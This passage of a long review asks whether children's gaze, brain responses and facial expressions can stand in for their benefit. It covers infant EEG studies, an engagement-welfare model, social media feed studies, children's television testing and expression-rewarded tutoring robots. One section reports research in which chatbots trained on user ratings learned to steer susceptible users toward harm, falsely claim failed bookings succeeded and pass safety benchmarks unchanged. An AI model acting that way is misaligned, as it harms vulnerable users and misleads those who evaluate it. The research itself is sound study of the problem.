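For the largest group of babies, a system built to maximise attention settled on the parent's angry face, with eyes looking straight at the baby. Gui and colleagues see this as support for a negativity bias, the idea that infants attend most to signs of possible threat. They also mention novelty, since babies of this age have seen many smiles and few scowls, and some parents may have made an angry face odd enough to puzzle the child. None of these explanations implies that the babies liked the angry face or that seeing more of it would benefit them.

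The result is weaker than it looks from the counts. The comparison between angry and happy faces that looked at the baby gave a Bayes factor of 3.24, so the data were about three times as likely if angry faces won more often as if they did not. When planning the study, Gui and colleagues had treated a factor of six as compelling. The "optimum" for each baby was also, in practice, the best of four photographs. Every final choice came from the four that began every session, and the algorithm rarely showed the other 12 because the researchers had tuned it to favor early leaders so that it would finish before the babies lost interest.

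The last column of the table gives a further reason for caution. It averages the first responses of 50 babies, including some who did not finish, and the photograph that the algorithm chose most often drew the weakest response. The overall lean towards happy faces fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). These results are compatible if babies differ, because a few very strong responses to a smile can outweigh many mild responses to a frown in the average. To check that the choices were not random, Gui and colleagues grouped the babies by the photograph the algorithm finally chose for them and confirmed that each group had responded most strongly to that photograph. But the algorithm had made its choices from those same recordings, so the check would tend to succeed even if a baby's responses varied a lot by chance. A second session with the same babies would be a better test.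 Gui and colleagues did rule out a simpler explanation, that babies respond most strongly to whichever photograph they see first. They showed 20 more babies the first four photographs in random order, and the one shown first drew the strongest response from five babies, the number expected by chance.

The experiment measured brain responses, not willingness to look. An experimenter started each picture only when the baby was facing the screen. If the baby looked away, a red spiral with a sound, or a rattle behind the screen, drew its gaze back. The experiment therefore does not show that babies would watch an angry face for longer. It does show that the optimiser had little information, because a deep dip counted the same whether a smile or a scowl had caused it. Only the adults in the room were watching for anything else, and they ended the session if the baby became distressed.

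Two related experiments by the same group used other social stimuli and also found that babies differed. *Real-time monitoring of infant theta power during naturalistic social experiences* (Throm, Gui and colleagues, 2023) replaced the photographs with a live actor, who varied gaze and voice, from baby talk to the noise of a toy. The algorithm searched for what maximised a brain rhythm linked to attention in 57 infants aged 6 to 12 months. Neither direct gaze nor baby talk was best overall. *Combining Real‐Time Neuroimaging With Machine Learning to Study Attention to Familiar Faces* (Throm, Gui and colleagues, 2024) blended the parent's face by degrees into a stranger's for 61 infants. The algorithm found an individual best face for 85% of those who completed the session, but the group as a whole showed no preference for parent or stranger. A company could take these results as a reason to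 personalise, but they don't show whether a baby's strongest response is to something pleasant, strange or alarming.

### Turning away

Once infants can look away at will, they can control how much stimulation they receive. In face-to-face play, a baby may stare at a parent, grow excited, look aside for a few seconds and then look back. A baby who cannot yet crawl or talk has few other ways to reduce the stimulation. *Early Visual Attention in Preterm and Fullterm Infants* describes the ability to shift gaze as a foundation for both self-regulation and exploration. Infants in the sticky period, who most need help with overstimulation, are therefore also the least able to relieve it themselves. When a two-month-old stares at a toy without looking away, the baby may need an adult to remove it.

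Babies also turn away for other reasons, and the head movement looks much the same to a camera whatever the reason. They may have habituated, or heard a door open. *Endogenous oscillatory rhythms and interactive contingencies jointly influence infant attention* suggests that internal regulatory mechanisms may partly determine when infants shift their attention during play. If so, some breaks would come whether or not the toy was still interesting.

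When a baby looks away, a parent can use the context to interpret why. If the baby is flushed and arching backwards, most parents wait. If the baby is craning towards the cat, they may talk about the cat. Rewarding an AI system for seconds of looking would favour drawing the baby's eyes back in both cases, and the baby would get fewer of the pauses that looking away normally provides. Later sections consider how a system could treat turning away as a signal to stop.

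### Children whose gaze works differently

Most of these findings come from a narrow range of children. Gui and colleagues did not invite infants with a sensory or motor impairment or any clinical condition, and ManyBabies 5 does not recruit infants with known visual impairments. Hunter and colleagues report that most research on infant attention has involved Western, middle-class families, although limited comparisons suggest that basic attention may vary with culture, income and the number of languages spoken at home. Excluding some infants makes sense in an experiment on typical development, but it leaves developers without evidence of what the same look means in the excluded children.

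Autistic children are the largest such group about which much is known. Many look less at faces, and a child who is looking at the floor may be listening closely. Some autistic people who can describe the experience say that eye contact is uncomfortable or makes it harder to follow what someone is saying. An autistic child could therefore look only briefly at a talking face because the face is uncomfortable, even if the story interests them. The tablet test for autism by Perochon and colleagues works because gaze and facial movement differ between autistic and other toddlers. Those differences would also distort a reward based on the average child.

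Brain responses to faces also differ between groups of children. Throm and colleagues (2024) list earlier studies that compared responses to a mother's face and a stranger's. In one, typically developing children between about three and four and a half responded more strongly to the stranger, while autistic children showed no such difference. In another, typically developing 12-month-olds also responded more strongly to the stranger, while infants with fragile X syndrome, a genetic condition that affects development, responded more strongly to their mother. A system that maximised this response would show the two groups of babies different faces, but that difference would not be evidence that one group was fonder of its mothers.

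A child with a visual impairment may not look directly at what they are attending to. A child with poor central vision may look slightly to one side of an object to see it better. Some children have eyes that move constantly, and a blind child may turn an ear towards the speaker and so face away from the camera. The tablet would record each of these children as inattentive, even though they had been following, and might respond with brighter pictures or louder voices.

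A long look may also reflect a child's difficulty moving their attention from one place to another. *Challenges with shifting, regardless of disengagement* concerns Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition in which people have this difficulty. A reward for looking would count such a look as success. The tablet's makers could not solve this by setting a separate standard for each diagnosis, because many conditions are undiagnosed at 18 months and children with the same diagnosis still differ.

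### Liking, learning and welfare

Looking can be good evidence that infants notice a difference, if enough infants take part. The first ManyBabies project, with 67 laboratories, confirmed that babies as a group attend longer to the high, melodic speech that adults in most cultures use with them than to ordinary adult speech. But individual babies' scores were unreliable. In a follow-up, McMillan and colleagues report no link between a baby's score and later vocabulary, but they could not tell whether the link was absent or the scores were too inconsistent to reveal it.

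Claims about learning have proved less secure. In a well-known 1999 experiment, 7-month-olds heard two minutes of nonsense syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti" and then heard new syllables that either kept the pattern or broke it. Fifteen of 16 infants attended longer when the new syllables broke the pattern, which suggested that they had learned an abstract rule. Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026), in *ManyBabies 3*, tested the same idea with a different set of syllables in 30 laboratories. Across the 650 infants in the main analysis, looking times did not differ between syllables that kept the pattern and syllables that broke it, and the statistical evidence for no effect was strong. *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?* reports a similar result for 74 infants tested twice. Their average scores were 0.499 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal looking.

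These results do not prove that infants cannot learn such rules, because an infant may learn something and not show it by looking longer. A child may also look at the tablet without learning anything. If a child watches a counting song for ten minutes, the recording shows only that the child's face was towards the screen. Finding out whether the child learned from the song would take a separate test, such as checking whether the child does something new with real objects the next day.

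Unlike a laboratory, a tablet in daily use could record thousands of looks from the same child, which would average out much of the noise and give a steadier estimate of which clips hold the child's gaze. It would not show why the child was looking, because averaging does not resolve the ambiguity in each look. McMillan and colleagues recommend combining looking with brain and bodily measures, and agreement between them can strengthen the case that an infant has noticed something. But all of these measures respond to attention or arousal, so a frightened child and a delighted one could score alike on all of them.

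Fetching the tablet, or pushing it away when a certain clip begins, is better evidence of what an 18-month-old likes than staring at it. None of these behaviors is evidence that watching benefits the child.

It is uncertain whether longer looking indicates better or worse welfare. *Early Visual Attention in Preterm and Fullterm Infants* cites research on preterm babies in which longer fixations around the original due date were associated with poorer focused attention and lower intelligence at age 12. The long looks probably reflected slower development and may not have caused these outcomes. But a system that treated longer looking as a sign that a baby was doing well would have tended to give higher scores to babies who later had more difficulty.

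## Why maximising attention can work against the person

A company that cared only about its users' welfare could still harm them by maximising their attention. Kleinberg and colleagues show how with a mathematical model of a platform that wants its users to be better off but can observe only what they do. The platform therefore takes longer sessions as a sign that users are happier, but whether that is right depends on why the sessions became longer.

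### Two selves and one session length

The user in the model has the impulsive self and the forward-looking self described earlier. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the forward-looking self's preferences as what the user actually wants. Three quantities describe the content:

- v̄/W compares v̄, the average value of an item to the forward-looking self, with W, what that self would gain by spending the same time elsewhere.
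- q, which they call span, is the probability after each item that the forward-looking self still wants more.
- p, which they call moreishness, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one.

A session has two phases. While the forward-looking self is interested, each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the items bring no value, but the user stays until one of them fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This second phase adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

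Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If expected welfare is negative, the forward-looking self foresees this and the user never opens the app.

Suppose that W is 1, v̄ is 3, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The average session lasts 5 items and gives a welfare of 10. Raising q to 0.9 doubles the session to 10 items and doubles welfare to 20. If p rises to 5/6 instead, the session also doubles to 10 items, but welfare halves to 5. The two changes look the same on a chart of average session length.

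As the platform raises p, sessions lengthen until p reaches 10/11. At that point the average session lasts 15 items and the user gains nothing from it. If p rises any further, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, sessions are always longest at the point where welfare is zero. They also work through a case in which more moreish items are more valuable. Welfare can then rise before it falls, but it is still zero when sessions are longest.

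In the model, when the content stays the same, longer sessions beyond a certain length go with lower welfare if p is greater than q, and with higher welfare if q is greater than p. If p is greater than q and v̄ is less than 2W, longer sessions go with lower welfare at every length. A platform cannot observe p or q, but it could ask users after their sessions how they felt about the time and check whether the answers get worse as sessions get longer.

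Content can also cause this problem without being moreish, if it holds people longer by taking more time to give them what they came for. For example, a long series of instructional videos might replace a short one that would have been enough.

### Without a reflective self

The model describes adults who use online platforms and needs changing to fit an 18-month-old. If the impulsive self makes every decision, the child goes on to another clip with probability p after each clip, and a session lasts 1/(1 − p) clips on average. That is 10 clips when p is 0.9 and 100 when p is 0.99. An adult who expects no benefit from a visit stays away, which limits how moreish a platform can make its content without losing the user. The child's own choices impose no such limit. The session ends when the child happens to lose interest, falls asleep or gets hungry, or when an adult takes the tablet away.

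v̄ can still stand for what a clip does for the child, and W for what the child would gain from playing on the floor or sleeping, but somebody else would have to estimate both. If the clips are worth less than the alternative, every extra clip adds to the loss, but if they are worth more, longer sessions are better, at least until the child stops benefiting. Taking the reflective self out of the model therefore does not imply that long sessions are bad for children, but it does remove the regret and quitting from which the company would have learned if they were.

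A parent can do part of the forward-looking self's job by deciding when the tablet comes out and when it goes away. But parents also have their own interests, and twenty quiet minutes may be worth a lot to someone cooking dinner even if the clips are worth little to the child. An adult who reopens an app has at least decided that it is worth their own time, whereas a parent may bring out the tablet again mainly because it keeps the child occupied.

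### Choosing the most-watched of 100 clips

Maximising attention can also do harm even when there is no conflict between two selves. Suppose the tablet has 100 clips. Each has a benefit for the child, B, and a salience, S, which is how strongly its motion, cuts and noises hold a child's eyes regardless of the clip's worth. B and S are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and their variances are 1 and 4. The time a child spends watching a clip, relative to the average clip, is B + S. The clip's effect on the child's welfare is B − 0.3S, because salience does some harm, perhaps by leaving the child overexcited.

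The software picks the clip that the child watches longest. Its expected effect on welfare follows in four steps:

1. The variance of attention is 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The most-watched clip therefore has an expected attention score of 2.51 × 2.24, or about 5.61.
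3. Benefit accounts for one fifth of the variance in attention and salience for four fifths, and the expected score divides in the same proportions. The chosen clip has an expected benefit of 1.12 and an expected salience of 4.49.
4. Its expected welfare is 1.12 − 0.3 × 4.49, or about −0.22.

A clip picked at random would have an expected welfare of zero, so the software does slightly worse than chance. If it could measure welfare directly, it would pick a clip scoring about +2.9 from the 100. Yet attention and benefit have a positive correlation of about 0.45 in this example. A developer who checked would find that children watch beneficial clips for longer, and might conclude that attention was safe to maximise.

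The result depends on how much salience reduces welfare. If its coefficient is c instead of 0.3, expected welfare is proportional to 1 − 4c, which is zero when c is 0.25. At 0.2, choosing the most-watched clip would raise expected welfare by 0.22. At 0.3, the expected loss grows from about 0.14 with 10 clips to about 0.34 with 10,000, because a larger library contains more extreme clips. These numbers are invented, and real clips could fall on either side of the threshold. Viewing time alone would not show which side, just as the brain response in Gui and colleagues' experiment could not show whether an angry face was good for a baby.

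### Engagement and stated preferences on social media

Adults can say what they want to see, so researchers can compare their answers with what an engagement-based system selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said for each tweet whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

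| Outcome | Engagement-based feed compared with the most recent tweets (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |

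Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the platform. But people said they wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in a feed sorted by recency. For tweets overall, they very slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the study does not show that engagement generally works against what people say they want. Twitter's algorithm also predicted deliberate acts such as replying and retweeting, so the results may not carry over to a system that rewards only looking.

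Milli and colleagues then reranked the same tweets by people's stated preferences. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to rerank, about half of them from the engagement-based feed.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a mismatch between the values that X's algorithm promoted and those of its users. The study asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values in autumn 2024, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that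 the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. In a replication, the second correlation was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain part of the mismatch. People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, probably because people often reply to object. Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The study recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and about 7% were replies, so this explanation rests on little data. If it is right, a system that counts every deliberate act as approval will sometimes be wrong. A system could make the same mistake with a toddler who stares at something upsetting.

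### Training that singles out susceptible users

Social media algorithms choose from existing posts, whereas a language model can learn to produce whatever earns a better reaction. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. The main chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most scenarios.

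In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another, a chatbot's booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

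Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The others gave good ratings for good advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the background information in the conversation and encouraged them to do harmful things, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version of the experiment, the background information implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such descriptions. Nobody had told the chatbot to treat the groups differently; it learned to because doing so earned the highest reward.

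This pattern is hard to detect with ordinary tests. On standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but made little difference to the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then steered more users away from booking.

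These experiments used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated behaviour was unrealistic. Real susceptible people might be harder to recognise or might rate harmful advice less generously. The researchers also found similar harmful behaviour in other models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

More recent work focuses on sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as a tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the user's message reveals it. *Position* (2026) argues that when people reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with agreement, and notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. In focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who could recognise and describe a chatbot's flattery still felt drawn in by it. This is evidence that rewarding approval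 affects real users, but it concerns flattery in general. The finding that a model can single out a small susceptible group comes from simulation.

Toddlers cannot decide not to look at a clip because it is bad for them, so a tablet trained to hold their attention would not need to single out a susceptible minority. It could still learn differences between children. If one child found it unusually hard to look away from faces, software trained to maximise looking would show that child more faces.

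### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Behavioural data alone cannot show the tablet's makers what a child really wants, however much they collect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both parts.

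Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is, so the data cannot rule out any reward function. The theorem assumes that the observer can already predict everything the person will do, so further recording would not help.

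Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be: the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment and always succeeds, or the person wants the opposite and always fails. Reversing every want and mistake in a sensible account also produces an account that is about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that sensible accounts are more complicated than the absurd ones because they have to describe human biases in detail.

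Suppose a child stares at a flashing clip for three minutes. The child may love the clip and be skilled at getting more of it. They may have no preference and look only because their eyes follow movement. Or they may dislike the clip and be unable to look away. Each explanation predicts the same three minutes of looking, given a suitable assumption about how the child's preferences lead to behaviour.

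People often judge what others want and agree on the answer, so the result does not mean that preferences are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about what others are likely to want and how they go wrong. They conclude that people must share such assumptions and did not get them from observation alone. Asking people what they want relies on these assumptions too, because an answer is another piece of behaviour. It is fairly safe to assume that an adult who says "show me less of this" usually means it. A developer who treats a toddler's gaze as a preference has to assume that children look at what they want to see, and the research on sticky fixation shows that this is sometimes false.

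### How a system can change the preferences it measures

A system that a person uses every day can change the person's preferences as well as measure them. The tablet could do this without any plan. For instance, a voice might come to draw the child's eyes only because it had often preceded exciting clips. The software would then record that the child "prefers" that voice and use it more often. The measurement would be accurate, but it would partly reflect what the software had played earlier.

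Training can also favour changing people when the change leads them to give higher rewards later. In another of Williams and colleagues' scenarios, simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience that raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, but it shows that a system can earn its reward by influencing what a person does next. They expected the effect to grow if training took more of the conversation into account, but when they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

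*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which supports personalisation, warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves people's preferences towards what is commercially or politically useful and then appears only to be serving them. Social media may already work partly this way. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so it had already partly shaped even the feed of recent tweets in their comparison. Epstein and colleagues propose a similar loop, in which people reply to posts they object to and then see more of them, but have not tested whether the replies cause the increase.

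The evidence for lasting change in adults is weaker than these arguments suggest. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the feed's ranking algorithm for up to three months had no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side. But political attitudes in adults may be unusually stable, and an 18-month-old has had much less time to form habits of attention. The child also has no earlier preferences to compare with the new ones.

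### When attention does predict satisfaction

The best argument for using attention signals is that they often work. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports what 18 specialists from platforms and research institutions agreed on at a workshop. Ranking by predicted engagement increases retention, meaning people keep choosing to come back, and the difference lasts for months or years. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Longer viewing is also more informative than a click. When YouTube began to count watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term.

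Retention is better evidence of benefit to the user than session length. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the forward-looking self decides whether to visit, so people who keep returning probably expect to benefit. But a platform may have to wait a long time for this evidence. When Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, they were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues also report that engagement and measures of quality often move in opposite directions, especially for political and health content.

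Attention can also predict what people say about their experience. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) found a strong correlation between viewers' questionnaire answers and behaviour such as likes and dwell time, although it still used the questionnaires as its main guide to satisfaction. But the same signal can mean different things in different products. In ordinary web search, someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a page they clicked has probably found it useful. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* that when an AI-written summary appears above the search results, a long visit may instead mean that the summary failed to answer the question, or that it made the person curious to read more. To learn which, they collected users' ratings of the summaries along with thousands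 of search records.

Supporters also say that involuntary signals are hard to fake. Viewing time is easier to fake, because *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found that people sometimes give implicit feedback intentionally to shape what a platform recommends. An 18-month-old will not look at a clip for that reason, but clip makers can still exploit the child's gaze by adding cuts and noises that attract looks without improving the clip.

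Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives nearly the best possible welfare if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A small library of calm picture stories, chosen by people who know what suits toddlers, might come close to meeting these conditions. The software could then use looking time to pick among stories that were all reasonably good, and a wrong pick would do the child little harm. In an open library of millions of clips, neither condition is likely to hold, and the company would need evidence other than attention that the clips benefit the child. With adults it can use surveys and retention, but a renewed subscription for the tablet would mainly show that the parents were satisfied.

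## Systems tuned on children's attention

In the 1960s, television producers began observing young children as they watched programmes and adjusting the programmes to hold their attention. Researchers have since built robots that adjust their own behaviour using rewards calculated from children's faces and gaze. In both cases, a better attention score may or may not come with better learning, so it matters what else each team measured.

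### Sesame Street and the distractor

The Children's Television Workshop produced Sesame Street to teach letters and numbers, which required children to watch the screen. Edward Palmer and the Workshop therefore built a device called the distractor. Liukas, in the personal newsletter *How to get to Sesame Street*, describes it as a slide projector that showed a new colour picture every seven and a half seconds, including buildings, leaves and Escher drawings. An assistant noted whether the children were looking at the programme or the pictures. According to Liukas, the Workshop released an episode only when it had scored more than 90% attention against the pictures.

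Two of the Workshop's researchers, Lewis Bernstein and Valeria Lovelace, later turned the method into an "eyes-on-screen" test for up to 15 children at once, so that the other children served as natural distractions. The Workshop also added letter-recognition tests. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, these gave more insight into what children knew than their behaviour alone did.

Attention data sometimes led producers to make a segment less eye-catching. The Association for Psychological Science describes a reading segment in which eye-movement recordings showed children looking at the faces and ignoring the words. The producers replaced the faces with silhouettes, and children then made the connection with the letters. The first version would have scored well on time spent facing the screen, so a system rewarded for that time would have kept the faces.

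The evidence that children learned from Sesame Street comes from separate studies of children who had watched it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Science in Educational Media* calls this summative research and reports lasting effects on academic skills and social behaviour, which high scores against the distractor could not have established.

### CoComelon and the Distractatron

Moonbug Entertainment, the London company that bought the toddlers' cartoon CoComelon in 2020, has used a very similar test. David Segal described it in The New York Times in May 2022. Once a month, children came to a London studio one at a time and watched a few episodes so staff could see which parts held their interest. For children over two, staff put a small second screen, called the Distractatron, a few feet from the main one. It looped dull everyday scenes, such as a man pouring coffee, each about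 20 seconds long. Someone made a note whenever the child glanced at it.

*‘CoComelon’ turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren’t addictive* (2026) says Moonbug tests its shows to make them "as attention-grabbing as possible". But a note that a child looked away does not determine how a show should change. If children lose interest during a song about washing hands, a writer can make the lesson clearer or replace it with something louder, and either change might keep the next child watching.

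In 2023 Moonbug hired the Center for Scholars and Storytellers, a research group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to develop principles for its preschool programmes. Moonbug (2026) published them in June. They include cutting distracting songs and side plots while a character deals with an everyday situation, and having characters speak to the audience and pause for children to answer. They do not cover attention testing, so it is unclear whether Moonbug still uses the Distractatron, or what it does when a test result conflicts with a principle. Such a conflict could arise over pauses for answers, because a child might glance at the other screen during one.

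Moonbug rejects the charge that its programmes are addictive or overstimulating. Its chief creative officer, Rich Hickey, says that it makes slow videos for bedtime as well as fast ones that encourage movement. The UCLA centre scored several pieces of Moonbug's existing content from zero to two against criteria drawn from research. Its director, Yalda Uhls, said in Variety's *Cocomelon Aims to Debunk ‘Addicting’ Concerns With Learning Principles* that most of it scored one. That is some evidence that years of attention testing had not removed all educational content from the episodes. But the scores, which Moonbug publicised with its reputation in mind, are experts' opinions of the videos, and nobody had tested what children learned from watching them.

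Shepherd and Kidd (2024), in *Visual engagement is not synonymous with learning in young children*, tested whether a child who is watching closely is learning, as the makers of children's media often assume. In their study, 3- to 6-year-olds learned the names of toys from a screen. Colourful moving backgrounds raised the share of time the children spent looking from 81% to 87%, but the children did not learn more names.

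### A robot rewarded for children's expressions

Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills*, let software do the tuning. Their robot, a furry machine about the size of a teddy bear, sat with children aged 3 to 5 while they learned Spanish words from a tablet game. A phone beside the robot filmed the child's face and ran a commercial program that estimated two things. Valence, from −100 to 100, is how positive or negative the expression looks. Engagement, from 0 to 100, is in this program a measure of how expressive the face is. The robot's reward combined them:

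Reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 × engagement

After each task in the game, the robot chose one of seven reactions, such as acting excited, looking frustrated, yawning or doing nothing. It used a learning method called SARSA to estimate how much reward each reaction would bring in each of 24 situations, and updated the estimates as the child's face changed. Each situation included whether the child's last answer was right, but a right answer earned the robot no reward.

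The formula could have favoured reactions that no teacher would want. A child with a neutral face (valence 0) and middling engagement (50) gives a reward of 50, while a visibly very upset child (valence −100, engagement 100) gives a reward of 60. In the classroom, the software never detected a child in a lasting negative state, so this problem did not arise, but the robot also could not learn how to respond to such a child.

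Gordon and colleagues recruited 34 children from three preschool classrooms for a two-month study. They left out seven children who had completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken instructions. That left nine children with the learning robot and nine with a robot whose reactions followed a fixed policy. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the fixed one (p = 0.025). The two groups did not differ significantly in either session alone.

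This result shows that the robot could influence the measure it was trained on. It is weaker evidence that the children were happier, because the same software produced both the reward and the result. The robot's movements and sounds barely affected engagement, which made up 60% of the reward. Only the robot's long yawn had a significant effect, which was to lower engagement. The children learned some Spanish, mostly the words that the game repeated most often, but Gordon and colleagues did not report whether the learning robot taught more words than the fixed one.

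### Adding learning to the reward

In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) used the same kind of robot but based half of its reward on learning. Children aged 4 to 6, all bilingual or learning English, met the robot once a week for six to eight weeks. It told them a picture-book story, asked questions about it, and invited them to retell it.

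The engagement half of the reward depended on whether the child answered the robot's questions and on how animated the child's face was compared with that child's usual range. An answer scored between 25 and 100, and silence between −100 and −25. A child who answered with a blank face therefore produced a higher reward than a lively child who said nothing. Answering is deliberate, though the child does not mean it as a rating of the robot.

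The learning half of the reward came from the child's retelling of the story. If no phrase matched the robot's story, the score was −100. A matching phrase with familiar words and easy grammar scored 0. A phrase scored 50 if it contained either a word new to the child or grammar at or above the child's level, and 100 if it contained both. Park and colleagues included engagement partly to keep the robot from always choosing the hardest story. The robot used Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, to learn what level of language suited each child, and chose stories to match from a library of 81 books.

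The test covered 25 uncommon words that experts had placed in four of the stories. Children chose one of four pictures for each word, so a child who guessed every time would get about 75% of the words wrong.

| Group | Children | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that adapted its stories | 22 | 74% | 51% |
| Robot with a fixed series of stories | 22, of whom two moved away | 75% | 61% |
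| No robot | 23 | 79% | 75% |

The difference between the two robots was about 0.7 standard deviations (p = 0.028). This is the best evidence for any of these systems, because a separate test measured something of value to the child and the comparison group also had a robot. Children in the adaptive group also leaned forward more often and had higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal.

The experiment does not show that rewarding facial expressions helped, because Park and colleagues did not test a robot rewarded for learning alone, which might have done as well or better. There was also little data for each child. The robot tried each of the 120 combinations of situation and action in its table fewer than four times on average, and its choices had not settled by the end. The group without a robot did not hear the stories at all, so its results are little help in judging how the robot compares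 with a teacher. Park and colleagues instead cite an earlier study in which a person read stories to children learning English. Those children made errors on 53% of the words when the reader explained them and on 68% when the reader did not.

### Four signals and a board game

Ahmad (then at Swansea University), Gao and colleagues came closer to rewarding attention alone in *Emotion and Memory Model for Social Robots* (2021). They had 24 children aged 10 to 12 play snakes and ladders with a robot that taught them words from an invented language. The robot could respond to events in the game in a positive, negative or neutral tone. The negative tone was competitive, with lines such as "I feel happy you might lose today".

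After each response, software awarded the robot up to one point, a quarter each for the child looking at it, smiling, speaking and gesturing. The software ignored what the child said and recognised only two gestures, a wave and a fist, so a complaint with a shaken fist would have earned the robot as much as a thank-you with a wave. In the vocabulary test after the game, the reward changed to one point for a remembered word and nothing for a forgotten one.

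| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the game for the child | Won | Lost | Won | Lost |
| Time looking at the robot (session 1 = 100) | 100 | 100 | 101 | 150 |
| Time smiling (session 1 = 100) | 100 | 76 | 133 | 78 |
| Words remembered, out of 6 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 |

Children looked at the robot about 50% longer in the last session, and Ahmad and colleagues count this as success in sustaining engagement. But the children also smiled less than in the session before, and remembered fewer of the words they had just been taught. The researchers had fixed the dice so that every child won the first and third games and lost the others, and the children smiled most when they won. Some of the reward for children's smiles may therefore have reinforced whatever tone the robot happened to use in games the child won.

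The study had no control group because the school's timetable did not allow one. Each session taught different words, and the drop in the last session could reflect harder words or the effect of losing. The algorithm pooled data from all 24 children, so it learned one policy for the group, which favoured the neutral tone by the fourth session.

*The Robot Who Tried Too Hard* (2015), by James Kennedy, Paul Baxter and Tony Belpaeme, describes a robot that taught children about prime numbers. Children improved significantly with a robot that only followed a teaching strategy, but not with one that also behaved socially and adapted to them. Nobody had trained either robot on attention, but any reward for getting children to look at a robot would probably make it more sociable, and a child watching the robot's face has less attention left for the numbers.

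The table sets these robots beside the two television tests.

| System | Who or what made the changes | What guided them | What the team checked |
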